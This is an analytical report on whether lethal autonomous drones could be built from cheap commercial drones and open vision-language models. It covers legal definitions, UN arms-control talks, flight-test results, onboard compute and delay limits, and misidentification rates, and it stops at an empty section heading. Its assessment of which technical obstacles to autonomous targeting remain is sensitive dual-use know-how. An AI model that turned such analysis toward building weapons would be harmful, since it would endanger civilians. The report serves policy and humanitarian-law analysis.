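# Lethal autonomous drones built from commercial hardware and general vision models: feasibility, proliferation and the debate over rules

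## What is the concern, and which ideas are needed to follow it?

A lethal autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that finds, chooses and attacks a target without a person deciding on that attack. Armed forces have had weapons with some of these abilities since the 1980s, but those were mostly expensive and built for narrow jobs such as shooting down incoming missiles. The newer concern is that someone could build a cheaper, more flexible version from civilian products. Small drones are consumer goods, and developers have released general vision models, which are neural networks that can interpret many kinds of images instead of performing one fixed recognition task. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the developer's involvement. Both the drones and the models are dual-use, which means that people make them for civilian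 purposes but can also use them in weapons.

If lethal autonomous drones can be built from commercial hardware and general vision models, many governments could afford them. So could non-state actors, meaning armed groups, criminal organisations or individuals who do not act for a government. The World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA) says autonomous weapons carry risks, including proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups, that could be catastrophic for international peace and security.

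The concern bundles together four claims:

1. A general vision model can recognise a target from a description. Older automatic target recognition, software that labels objects in sensor data as possible targets, generally had to learn each type of object from many labelled examples. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, can look for something that its user describes in ordinary words.
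2. The model can run on equipment that anyone can buy. It has to fit on the onboard computer, the small computer that the drone itself carries, and it has to work fast enough to steer by.
3. The resulting weapon needs no link to a human. It can finish an attack after its operator has lost contact with it, or has never tried to keep contact.
4. Such weapons therefore spread to more users.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model might identify a tank in a clear photograph but still be too slow to use on a moving drone. Drones that fly and attack well on their own might still spread very little, because human pilots are cheap or explosives are harder to get than software. How accurate recognition must be also depends on who uses the weapon. An army that intends to obey the law needs a weapon that reliably avoids harming civilians, so a group that intends to kill civilians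 may accept an error rate that rules the weapon out for the army.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. UN texts add the word "lethal" and abbreviate the term to LAWS. Governments and lawyers word the definition differently, but its core hardly changes. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the US Department of Defense directive on the subject, which describes a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words. UN drafts add "identify" before "select".

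The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates it, its sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", for instance the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it has chosen a kind of target, and perhaps an area and a length of time, but does not know which vehicle will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

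The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group that works on these weapons, clarifies that a weapon stays in the category even if a human set the parameters of its targets, or if its users employ it only to damage objects or to injure. The ICRC (2026) called a later draft of this characterisation workable and warned states against narrowing it. In September 2026, as delegates settled the final wording, the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the test is what a system is capable of doing. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. A weapon made from a camera drone or a downloadable vision model therefore falls within the characterisation if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator, even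 though nobody designed the drone or the model to kill.

### Remote control, terminal guidance and older automatic weapons

Software may keep a remotely piloted drone level, but a person watches the camera feed, chooses the target and steers.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a human has already chosen. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because navigating or "locking on" to a predefined target is different from selecting one. The US directive calls weapons semi-autonomous if they are meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

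The term "specific group" can be read too broadly. A commander who orders an attack on "that column of vehicles" has picked the targets, but an order to attack "any armoured vehicle in this valley" leaves the choice to the software. In den Bosch made the same distinction. A specific group is one the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, while a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category remains autonomous. An observer could easily confuse the two kinds of drone, because both carry a camera and software that follows objects, and both fly the last stretch alone. Footage of a drone homing in on a truck therefore does not show whether a person or the software picked the truck.

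Another difficulty is that the ICRC's definition, which does not require artificial intelligence, already covers mines and ship defence guns. A mine explodes when something presses on it or passes near it, without anyone approving the particular victim. The best-known ship defence gun, the American Phalanx, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, Phalanx searches for and detects targets, evaluates threats, tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement.

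Most of these older systems differ from the feared drone in how armed forces use them. The ICRC finds that militaries generally aim autonomous weapons only at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. A drone with a general vision model could operate without any of these limits. It can fly over a town and target whatever its user describes. Mines show what can happen when such limits are missing. Armies have used them far less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, and the ICRC calls the humanitarian consequences unacceptable.

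Writers on the subject often describe the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The loop is the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The pilot of a remotely controlled attack drone is in the loop, because no attack happens unless the pilot carries it out. A sailor supervising Phalanx is on the loop, because the gun acts by itself but the sailor can stop it. A soldier who has buried a mine and left is out of the loop and cannot stop the explosion. These labels are rough, since a supervisor with two seconds to react is formally on the loop but may have little real control. A weapon can also move from one category to another during a mission. If a supervised drone loses its radio link and the software carries on alone, the supervisor is out of the loop.

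### Cheap drones and the effect of jamming

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap drone whose pilot watches its camera feed, usually through a headset. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts the price of the Ukrainian attack version at $300 to $400, and Ukrainian output at about 3 million in 2025, compared with 3,000–5,000 in 2022. Adding software can still leave the price in the hundreds of dollars. TechRadar's *Cheaper than an iPhone* reports a price of $500 for a Ukrainian FPV drone with AI guidance, though product descriptions may use "AI guidance" to mean only terminal guidance.

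A loitering munition is a weapon that can circle over an area until it finds or receives a target, then dives into it and explodes. Purpose-built models cost far more. Straits Research, a market-research firm, gives 2026 prices of about $30,000 for the Polish Warmate and $70,000 to $90,000 for the American Switchblade 600. These are a vendor's estimates, and a 2025 article on the trade site DroneXL, *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?*, gives a higher figure. Long-range one-way attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed fall in a similar price range. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses an estimate of $35,000 each, and Just Security gives a ceiling of $50,000. The categories overlap at the low end of the price range, where Straits Research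 lists a Ukrainian FPV-type weapon at about $1,000 as a loitering munition.

On these figures, one Warmate or Switchblade 600 costs as much as 75 to 300 basic FPV drones. Some loitering munitions can already select targets by themselves. If software gave cheap drones that ability, it would have many more possible buyers, which is why the argument about proliferation depends so heavily on the argument about hardware.

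Radio jamming is much of the reason militaries want autonomous drones. An FPV drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands the same way. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot loses the picture or the controls. This tends to happen when the drone is flying low, close to the enemy's jammers and far from its operator. Software on the onboard computer needs neither signal. An army may therefore want more autonomy so that more of its drones reach their targets, even if it has no wish to take people out of the decision.

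That motive is not always a reason to build an autonomous weapon, however, because terminal guidance is enough if the pilot has marked the target before the signal fails. Letting software select the target becomes attractive when jamming covers the whole approach, so that the pilot never sees the target, or when one operator is supposed to launch more drones than one person can watch. The pressure to do so also depends on how well jamming works, which changes quickly. In Ukraine, where AI-assisted weapons are already in use, a jamming technique that works today may be useless by next month, as Just Security points out. Each time pilots get their signal back, one reason for letting software choose targets weakens.

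### Three principles of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds governments and organised armed groups that are parties to a conflict, whatever technology they use. A criminal gang outside any armed conflict comes under ordinary criminal law. Three principles of humanitarian law recur in discussions of autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to verify that the target is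 lawful.

Whether a person or object may lawfully be attacked depends on more than appearance. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected from attack if he acts for personal gain, but if he is helping the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses that protection for as long as he does so. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Objects raise a milder form of the same problem. A warship is military by nature, but a lorry or a house becomes a military objective only in particular circumstances, which can change after launch. An attack could therefore be unlawful even if the model recognised exactly what its user described.

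Proportionality also raises a problem of timing. Sari points out that an attacker can start weighing civilian harm only after verifying that the target is a military objective. But someone who sends a drone to hunt a class of vehicles does not know at launch which vehicle it will target or who will be standing next to that vehicle.

### The CCW and the rule of consensus

Most of the diplomacy on these weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty adopted in 1980 that now has 128 parties. Its protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and the parties can add new protocols. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal expert meetings took place from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since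 2017. Since 2024 the Group has been tasked with formulating elements of an international instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Group's successive drafts are known as the rolling text. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text by objecting. In practice the chair looks for wording that every party will accept, and drops the passage if there is none. The United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records how a paragraph on proliferation was lost this way. Under that paragraph, in the December 2025 draft, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because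 it is treaty language. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, thought that "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so he deleted the paragraph. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the loss but kept working on the text.

Consensus has the advantage of keeping the major military powers in the talks. Days after the report was adopted, Russia called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject and said in the same statement that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A state with that view loses nothing by taking part, since it can refuse any wording it dislikes. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia did this in November 2026, when it would not accept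 the word "negotiate" and the conference ended without launching treaty negotiations.

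## What can a general vision model do on a small drone?

Since 2025, civilian researchers have flown small drones with general vision models in hundreds of test flights. The drones could find objects from a written description and follow simple route instructions. Success rates in real flights ranged from about 25% to more than 90%, and the drones often flew slowly towards stationary objects. Both the successes and the failures result from how these models process an image and how much computing hardware a small aircraft can carry.

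### How a vision transformer processes an image

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue. Older image software mostly used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the grid to combine neighbouring pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can process images without convolutions if it first trains on enough data.

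A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 16 pixels wide, an image of 512 by 512 pixels gives 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in all. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix and adds information about the patch's position in the image. The result is a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch in later calculations. Language models represent pieces of words in the same way, which is why one network can handle both.

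At this point each token describes only its own patch. A patch of red cloth could belong to a jacket, a tent or a flag, and the surrounding patches are needed to tell which. Attention is the step that mixes in information from them. From every token the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further lists of numbers. It then compares each query with every key:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

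Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the patches, and d is the length of one key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of patches. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the patch of red cloth scores 2 with itself, 1 with a patch of rucksack and 0 with a patch of rock. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The new token for the red patch is the weighted average of the three patches' values. After many such layers, a token carries information about the whole object and its setting.

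The amount of computation rises steeply with image size. With 1,024 patches, the network computes about a million scores per layer. Doubling the width and height of the image gives 4,096 patches and almost 17 million scores. Developers therefore tend to shrink the image or process it in tiles, which can make small objects harder to detect. At a distance of 100 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a strip 200 metres wide. If the image is 512 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 40 centimetres, and a hiker half a metre across is little more than one pixel wide. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) steered drones with unmodified vision-language models, and their paper, *See, Point, Fly*, lists small and distant targets among the method's weaknesses.

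### Matching a picture to words

A vision transformer turns an image into numbers, but those numbers have no connection to language until training creates one. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model that learned this connection from pictures and the texts that accompany them. Its image encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder converts a sentence into an embedding of the same length. In training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures and texts and predicts which text belongs to which picture. A batch of four pairs allows 16 picture-text pairings, of which 4 are correct. Training adjusts the encoders until the embeddings of matching pairs point in nearly the same direction and those of mismatched pairs point in different directions.

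The usual measure of whether two embeddings point the same way is cosine similarity. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists. The highest possible result is 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a rescue drone photographs a stranded hiker, and the image encoder returns (0.6, 0.8, 0). The team has typed in three descriptions:

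| Description | Text embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a hiker stranded on a mountainside" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| "an empty red tent" | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0 + 0.64 + 0 | 0.64 |
| "a boulder" | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 + 0 + 0 | 0.36 |

All the embeddings here have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. The first description has the highest similarity, and multiplying the similarities by 10 and applying softmax gives it a weight of about 96%.

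That figure only ranks the supplied descriptions against each other. A scarecrow in an anorak might produce the embedding (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), whose similarity to the hiker sentence would be 0.86, again the highest of the three. The team can set a minimum similarity, but a threshold strict enough to exclude the scarecrow may also exclude a hiker whose jacket is half covered by snow.

CLIP also compares a sentence with a picture as a whole, which makes it poorly suited to searching a landscape. *SkySearcher* (Vianello, Morilla-Cabello and colleagues, 2026) tested a drone that steered by plain image-text similarity in 107 simulated outdoor searches. It succeeded in 5.6% of them, because the similarity score could not single out one object in a wide view. *Grounded Vision-Language Navigation for UAVs with Open-Vocabulary Goal Understanding* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used similarity only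 to pick the goal image that best fitted an instruction, and a separate planner chose the route. This system worked in real flights indoors and outdoors.

Newer vision-language models avoid this problem by feeding the image tokens into a language model along with the words of the question. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) examines a small model that cuts a large photograph into tiles, adds a thumbnail of the whole scene, and condenses each tile from 1,024 tokens to 64 before passing them to the language model. The language model then generates an answer one token at a time. The answer can include coordinates, so many of these models can draw a box around the hiker as well as confirm that there is one.

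### Which barrier falls

A conventional detector scores each candidate region of an image against a fixed list of classes and has no output for anything else. If a rescue service wants to add stretchers to the list, developers have to collect pictures of stretchers from many angles and in different light, pay people to draw a box around each one, and retrain the network. With a vision-language model, the rescuers can type "stretcher" and then type something else before the next flight, without retraining the network.

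A general vision model therefore removes the need to collect and label images for each new object. In obstacle-avoidance tests by Hu and colleagues, the vision-language model located obstacles by itself with 88.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.2% when a separate detector with a fixed list of objects located them instead.

Test images are still needed to find out how well the model recognizes what a typed word describes. Unusual subjects can also require extra training. Cracks and corrosion look different on concrete and on steel, so *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026), a paper on drone inspection of infrastructure, still calls for fine-tuning for each field. It also warns that vision-language models may report defects that aren't there or contradict themselves in ways that are hard to check automatically.

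A fixed list of recognisable objects hardly limits someone who looks for only a few familiar things. *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026) paired a lightweight detector with a language model to avoid the computation a vision-language model requires. All of its test missions succeeded and took up to 36% less time than flying back and forth over the area. The small specialised models on drones in Ukraine reflect a similar trade-off.

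### From words to movements

A language model produces tokens, which can represent movements as well as words. The simplest approach keeps the output as text. An engineer describes the drone's commands to the model, which converts a request such as "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into a list of waypoints. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that models are slow when they write free-form programs. One project cut the delay to under half a second by restricting the model to a tiny programming language with words like "move" and "rotate".

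Exact movements are hard to express in text. Hu and colleagues gave a set of simulated navigation tasks to a model that had not been retrained for flying. It completed 7% of them when it wrote its movements as text, and all of them when it instead marked a point on the camera image, which ordinary camera geometry converted into a direction of flight.

Vision-language-action models take more work. According to *JustRUA* (2026), developers train an existing vision-language model further on large collections of robot data, which pair what a robot's camera recorded with what the robot did next. One technique divides each movement into numbered steps, such as single degrees of a turn, and adds the numbers to the model's vocabulary. Another attaches a small network that outputs positions directly. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) used such a network to produce the next twelve waypoints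 ten times a second, while a standard flight controller kept the aircraft stable and followed them.

*JustRUA* also describes a more recent line of work that puts a general-purpose model with no robot training in charge of a robot. The results depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that its models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for that robot. Drones are a fairly easy case because every commercial drone comes with such a controller.

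### Civil flight studies

Hu and colleagues flew 55 real trials in offices, corridors, parks and campus walkways. The tasks included flying to a named object, avoiding obstacles, following a person and working out an indirect request, such as finding something for a person who is thirsty. A trial succeeded if the drone followed the instruction without a collision. For most tasks, this meant ending within a metre of the target with the target in view. The success rate was 92.7%. Obstacle avoidance was the weakest, with 7 successes in 10.

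The same method did far worse when Vianello and colleagues ran it in their simulated searches, which covered much larger areas. It succeeded in 22.5% of them. They attribute this to the lack of a map, which left the drone with no record of where it had already looked once it drifted off course. Their own system, which combines a small vision-language model with a map of likely locations, succeeded in 81.3% of the searches. When it sees a lake or a dock, for example, it raises the estimated chance of finding a rowing boat nearby. Of the four settings, it did worst in a model of Venice, where narrow alleys hid the targets and it succeeded in 68% of searches.

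Much of that success came from the software around the vision model. When Vianello and colleagues stopped the planner from following such clues and taking second looks, success fell to 29.6% with the same vision model. Second looks matter because first identifications from the air are often wrong. In one search, the model mistook a truck's tyres for a bicycle until the drone came closer. The real-world evidence for the system is limited to one search of an area 22 by 20 metres, in which a human pilot flew the drone to the points the system chose. The drone ended up less than a metre from the right position.

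Navigation by instruction has been tested in more real flights, but with lower success rates. In *AirNav* (January 2026), the best model completed 53 of 200 real-world tasks, while two older methods completed 1 and 2. By October, Liu and colleagues had reached a 48% success rate in 100 flights at four sites. Half of the instructions named one landmark and half named two, which the drone had to reach in the right order. All the computing ran on board, and nobody took over the controls during a flight. In earlier simulated tests, the drone often passed through the goal area without stopping. Liu and colleagues say that noticing errors and recovering from them remain open problems. In an earlier test of fully onboard flight, *GRaD-Nav++* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 67% success on tasks that the model had trained on and 50% on new ones.

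Drone inspection with general models has mostly been tested in simulation. In *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection*, Herron, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks such as finding and reading a pressure gauge in a virtual plant. In the first attempts the drones moved wrongly or left jobs unfinished, so the researchers added a step in which the model checks the result of each action. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 120 simulated missions, some of them inspections, and found that among general models with no drone-specific training, larger ones did better. *Language-Guided Generation for Personalized Inspection Planning* (2025) includes a real flight, in which a drone checked that a laboratory door was closed and that the right type of robot stood inside. But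 a workstation had calculated the whole route in advance from a 3D scan of the room, so the drone had little to decide in the air.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of general models as pilots in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*. They tested ten models in simulation and flew five of them on a real drone, for 100 single-drone flights. The best general model reached a visible, stationary object in 100% of its flights and found a hidden one in 80%. When the object moved, the model failed every time because each new command arrived too late. Each percentage is based on five flights per task and model. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would still succeed in all five flights in about one series in thirteen.

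None of these success rates distinguishes between a drone that found nothing and one that stopped at the wrong object. Finding nothing is usually the worse failure for a search party, but for a weapon, stopping at the wrong object is usually worse.

### General models and other robots

Few published drone tests have used the newest general models, but these models have been tested on other robots. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, could keep its own notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. The next two models succeeded in 43 and 41.

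Results varied widely around the average. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. The models almost always failed to load a dishwasher, getting five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A drone that only has to fly somewhere needs navigation, which the models had already mastered.

A model can steer a robot to the right place and still misunderstand what is there. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how five Claude models behaved in written scenarios and in simulated versions of the same scenarios. The models nearly always chose well in the written versions, but when controlling a simulated robot they often misread their surroundings, and the smallest model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures,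 so the rate would be lower in ordinary use. Even so, a model's answers to questions about a scene may be a poor guide to how it will act in one.

### Memory and delay

The memory needed to store a model's parameters is the number of parameters times the bits used for each. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 12 billion bits, or 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format in training, it needs 6 gigabytes. Going from 16 bits to 4 means rounding every parameter to one of 16 values, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, and no small drone can carry a computer with that much fast memory.

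A model needs memory for its parameters and for its intermediate results on the image and the text so far. In the setup that Park and colleagues measured, a 2-billion-parameter model used more than twice as much memory as its parameters alone.

Memory also affects speed. To generate one token, the computer generally has to read all the parameters once. If its memory delivers 100 gigabytes per second, a 1.5-gigabyte model needs at least 15 milliseconds per token, and an answer of 30 tokens takes almost half a second. Processing the image takes additional time.

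A drone keeps moving while its computer works. The distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the delay, so half a second at 20 metres per second is 10 metres. The same sum for delays that researchers have measured shows how much depends on the model and on the speed of flight:

| Case | Delay | Distance at 2 m/s | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight model of Liu and colleagues, time between new sets of waypoints | 0.1 s | 0.2 m | 2 m |
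| Round figure from the text | 0.5 s | 1 m | 10 m |
| Small onboard model of Azimi and colleagues, answering questions about inspection images | 2.76 s | 5.5 m | 55 m |
| GPT-6 Astra controlling a simulated walking robot | 40 s | 80 m | 800 m |

The last row comes from the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, or more than two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator paused its physics during every call, but a real robot would have fallen over while waiting. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that the same model was also slow at controlling robot arms. On one benchmark it needed nearly eight minutes per attempt, roughly nine times as long as specialised models.

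The delay matters less at low speed. The simulated drones of Vianello and colleagues cruised at 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and at that speed a delay of two or three seconds does little harm if the target stays still. Moving targets are harder because the model's answer gives the target's position when the camera took the picture. In the outdoor simulations by Park and colleagues, the targets moved at only 0.3 metres per second, and the slower models still lost many of them.

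Large models therefore suit decisions that stay valid for a while. An instruction such as "search the lake shore next" still holds after five seconds, whereas "turn two degrees left" is useless after one second in a gust of wind. Engineers usually have the flight controller correct the drone's flight hundreds of times a second, while a small fast model or a conventional program steers. A large model, if there is one, sets the goal and checks the result. In the Galbot Team's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra followed 92% of one set of route instructions, but it took long detours when searching for objects.

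### Why a remote server brings back the radio link

A drone could avoid the memory limit by sending its pictures to a larger computer on the ground. Azimi and colleagues found that their model took 2.76 seconds per question on the onboard computer and 0.72 seconds on a server, not counting the time to send the picture. To represent the network, they used a recording of a real mobile-phone connection. It averaged 65 megabits per second in its good stretches and 2.1 in a bad one, and at times it dropped to zero. A one-megabyte picture is 8 megabits, so it would take about an eighth of a second to send at the higher speed and almost four seconds at the lower. At the lower speed, the server would be slower overall than the drone's own computer.

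That recording came from an ordinary network, with no one trying to disrupt it. Jamming would make the bad stretches longer or permanent. A drone that depends on a server has the same weakness as one with a human pilot, because it needs a working link at the moment of decision. A weapon could therefore finish its attack without a link only if its model were small enough to run on board, and many of the most impressive results come from models far too large for that. The search system of Vianello and colleagues is a compromise. It consulted a large remote model once, before take-off, to work out which clues to look for, and did the rest on board.

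### Are the limits temporary?

Recent progress is the main reason to expect the limits to fade. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, rates each system by its odds of beating an older reference model. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system's rating rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the whole year before. General language models took the top two places, ahead of every system built for robots. On five benchmarks the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months.

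Small models are improving too, which matters more for drones. The vision part of the flight model by Liu and colleagues has 0.8 billion parameters, yet it located objects in aerial images more accurately than GPT-5.5, a far larger general model from OpenAI (67.1% against 61.6%). If developers can keep fitting the abilities of large models into small ones, limited memory will be much less of a constraint.

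The opposing case is that the best results still come from large, slow, expensive models. According to Playground's own analysis, robots are still slow, most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, and the smartest systems cost the most. Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that larger models do better, but extra parameters need more memory and power and add delay, which is a problem for a drone with a small battery. *VICTR* (2026) reports a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms directly. The model put a square piece on a peg in 20% of attempts and never completed a sorting task. The paper concludes that general models already plan well, but that carrying out the movement is the bottleneck and specialised models still have the advantage.

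However, much of the evidence for lasting limits concerns gripping objects with hands, which a drone in flight does not have to do. The delay is harder to dismiss. Faster chips will shorten it, but a drone's weight, heat and battery limit which chips it can carry, and developers may use the gains to run bigger models instead of getting quicker answers. In real flights by Park and colleagues, a 2-billion-parameter model that they had trained specially for flying succeeded 55% of the time, against 45% for the best general model, largely because it responded faster and so could keep up with moving objects. Before that training, it had succeeded in none. These results suggest that a small model with special training is the most likely way to overcome the delay. This brings back some of the work that general models were supposed to save, but a developer has to do it only once, for flying in general,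 and not again for every new object.

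## How often would such a weapon pick the wrong target?

Suppose a drone looks down on 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters. Its software flags 95% of the fighters and 2% of everyone else. That makes 19 fighters and about 20 other people (2% of 980), so about half of the people it flags are not fighters. If only 2 of the 1,000 people are fighters, the software still flags about 20 others, and about nine in ten of the people it flags are not fighters. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the share of wrong targets rises because the base rate, the share of people in view who are fighters, is lower.

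| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% | 96.5% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 51% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 91% | 98.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 98.0% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the software labels correctly. It stays between 96% and 98% in every row, and is slightly higher where nearly every flag is wrong, because most people in view are not fighters and the software correctly does not flag most of them. With 20 fighters in view, software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

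Benchmarks often contain about as many examples of each class, as in the first row of the table, so a good score is easy to misread. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes the same mistake in medicine. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but is also positive for 5% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. Medical students and staff have tended to overlook this, and the paper recommends counting people instead of combining percentages.

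The general formula, with s for the share of fighters flagged, q for the share of others flagged and π for the base rate, is:

share of flags that are right = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this calculation to software that predicts violent crime by defendants awaiting trial. At a given base rate, the share of flags that are right depends on the ratio s/q, which is how many times likelier the software is to flag a true case than a false one. The software in the example flags 95% of fighters and 2% of other people, so its ratio is 47.5. If 2% of people are fighters, the ratio must be 49 for half the flags to be right and 441 for 90% to be right. To reach 441 while still flagging 95% of fighters, the software could flag only about one in 460 other people. Adjusting the model's confidence scores so that "90% sure" is right 90% of the time would not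 help, because the software would still rank people in the same order.

If the software takes a second look at each flagged person, it tends to repeat its errors. The same model examines both images, and a shepherd whose stick resembles a rifle is still carrying it two seconds later. A second look would remove almost all the errors if it were independent of the first. The software would then flag about 18 of the 19 fighters again and, on average, fewer than one of the 20 others.

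Whoever decides where to launch the weapon therefore controls much of its error rate. Even mediocre software would mostly choose correctly over a trench line that civilians have fled, because half the people in view may be fighters. In a market town, fighters could be so rare that most of the people selected by even excellent software would be civilians.

### Scenes unlike the training data

The 95% and 2% in the example are invented, and real rates change with the scene. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three conventional detectors to find people in daylight search-and-rescue images, then added simulated rain, smoke, dust and darkness to the test images. On one of the two image collections, rain made the detectors miss at most 11% of the people they would otherwise have found. When the simulated light was as low as at a dim dusk, none of the three found anyone. On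 300 real night images, they found 2 of 759 people. Training on darkened images helped a little in the simulation but not on the real night images.

These failures are hard to predict. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, but one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and only 6% in the dust.

Vehicle detectors trained on aerial images from one region also do worse in another, where the roads, vehicles and light are different. Fang, Jeon and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, report this in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025). The general vision-language models they tried did poorly even at deciding whether an image contained a car. Such models are trained on pictures from everywhere, but few of those pictures are aerial.

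Combining different types of image does not remove the problem either. In *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025), a drone detector that combined image types scored 60 out of 100 in sunshine, 41 at night and 33 in fog.

Most of the errors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured were missed people. Failing to detect people at night can endanger bystanders, even though a missed fighter survives. If a weapon can recognise a truck at dusk but not the family standing beside it, any check for civilians will wrongly show the area as clear. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this failure silent, because an empty result looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has missed everyone.

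### Small objects seen from above

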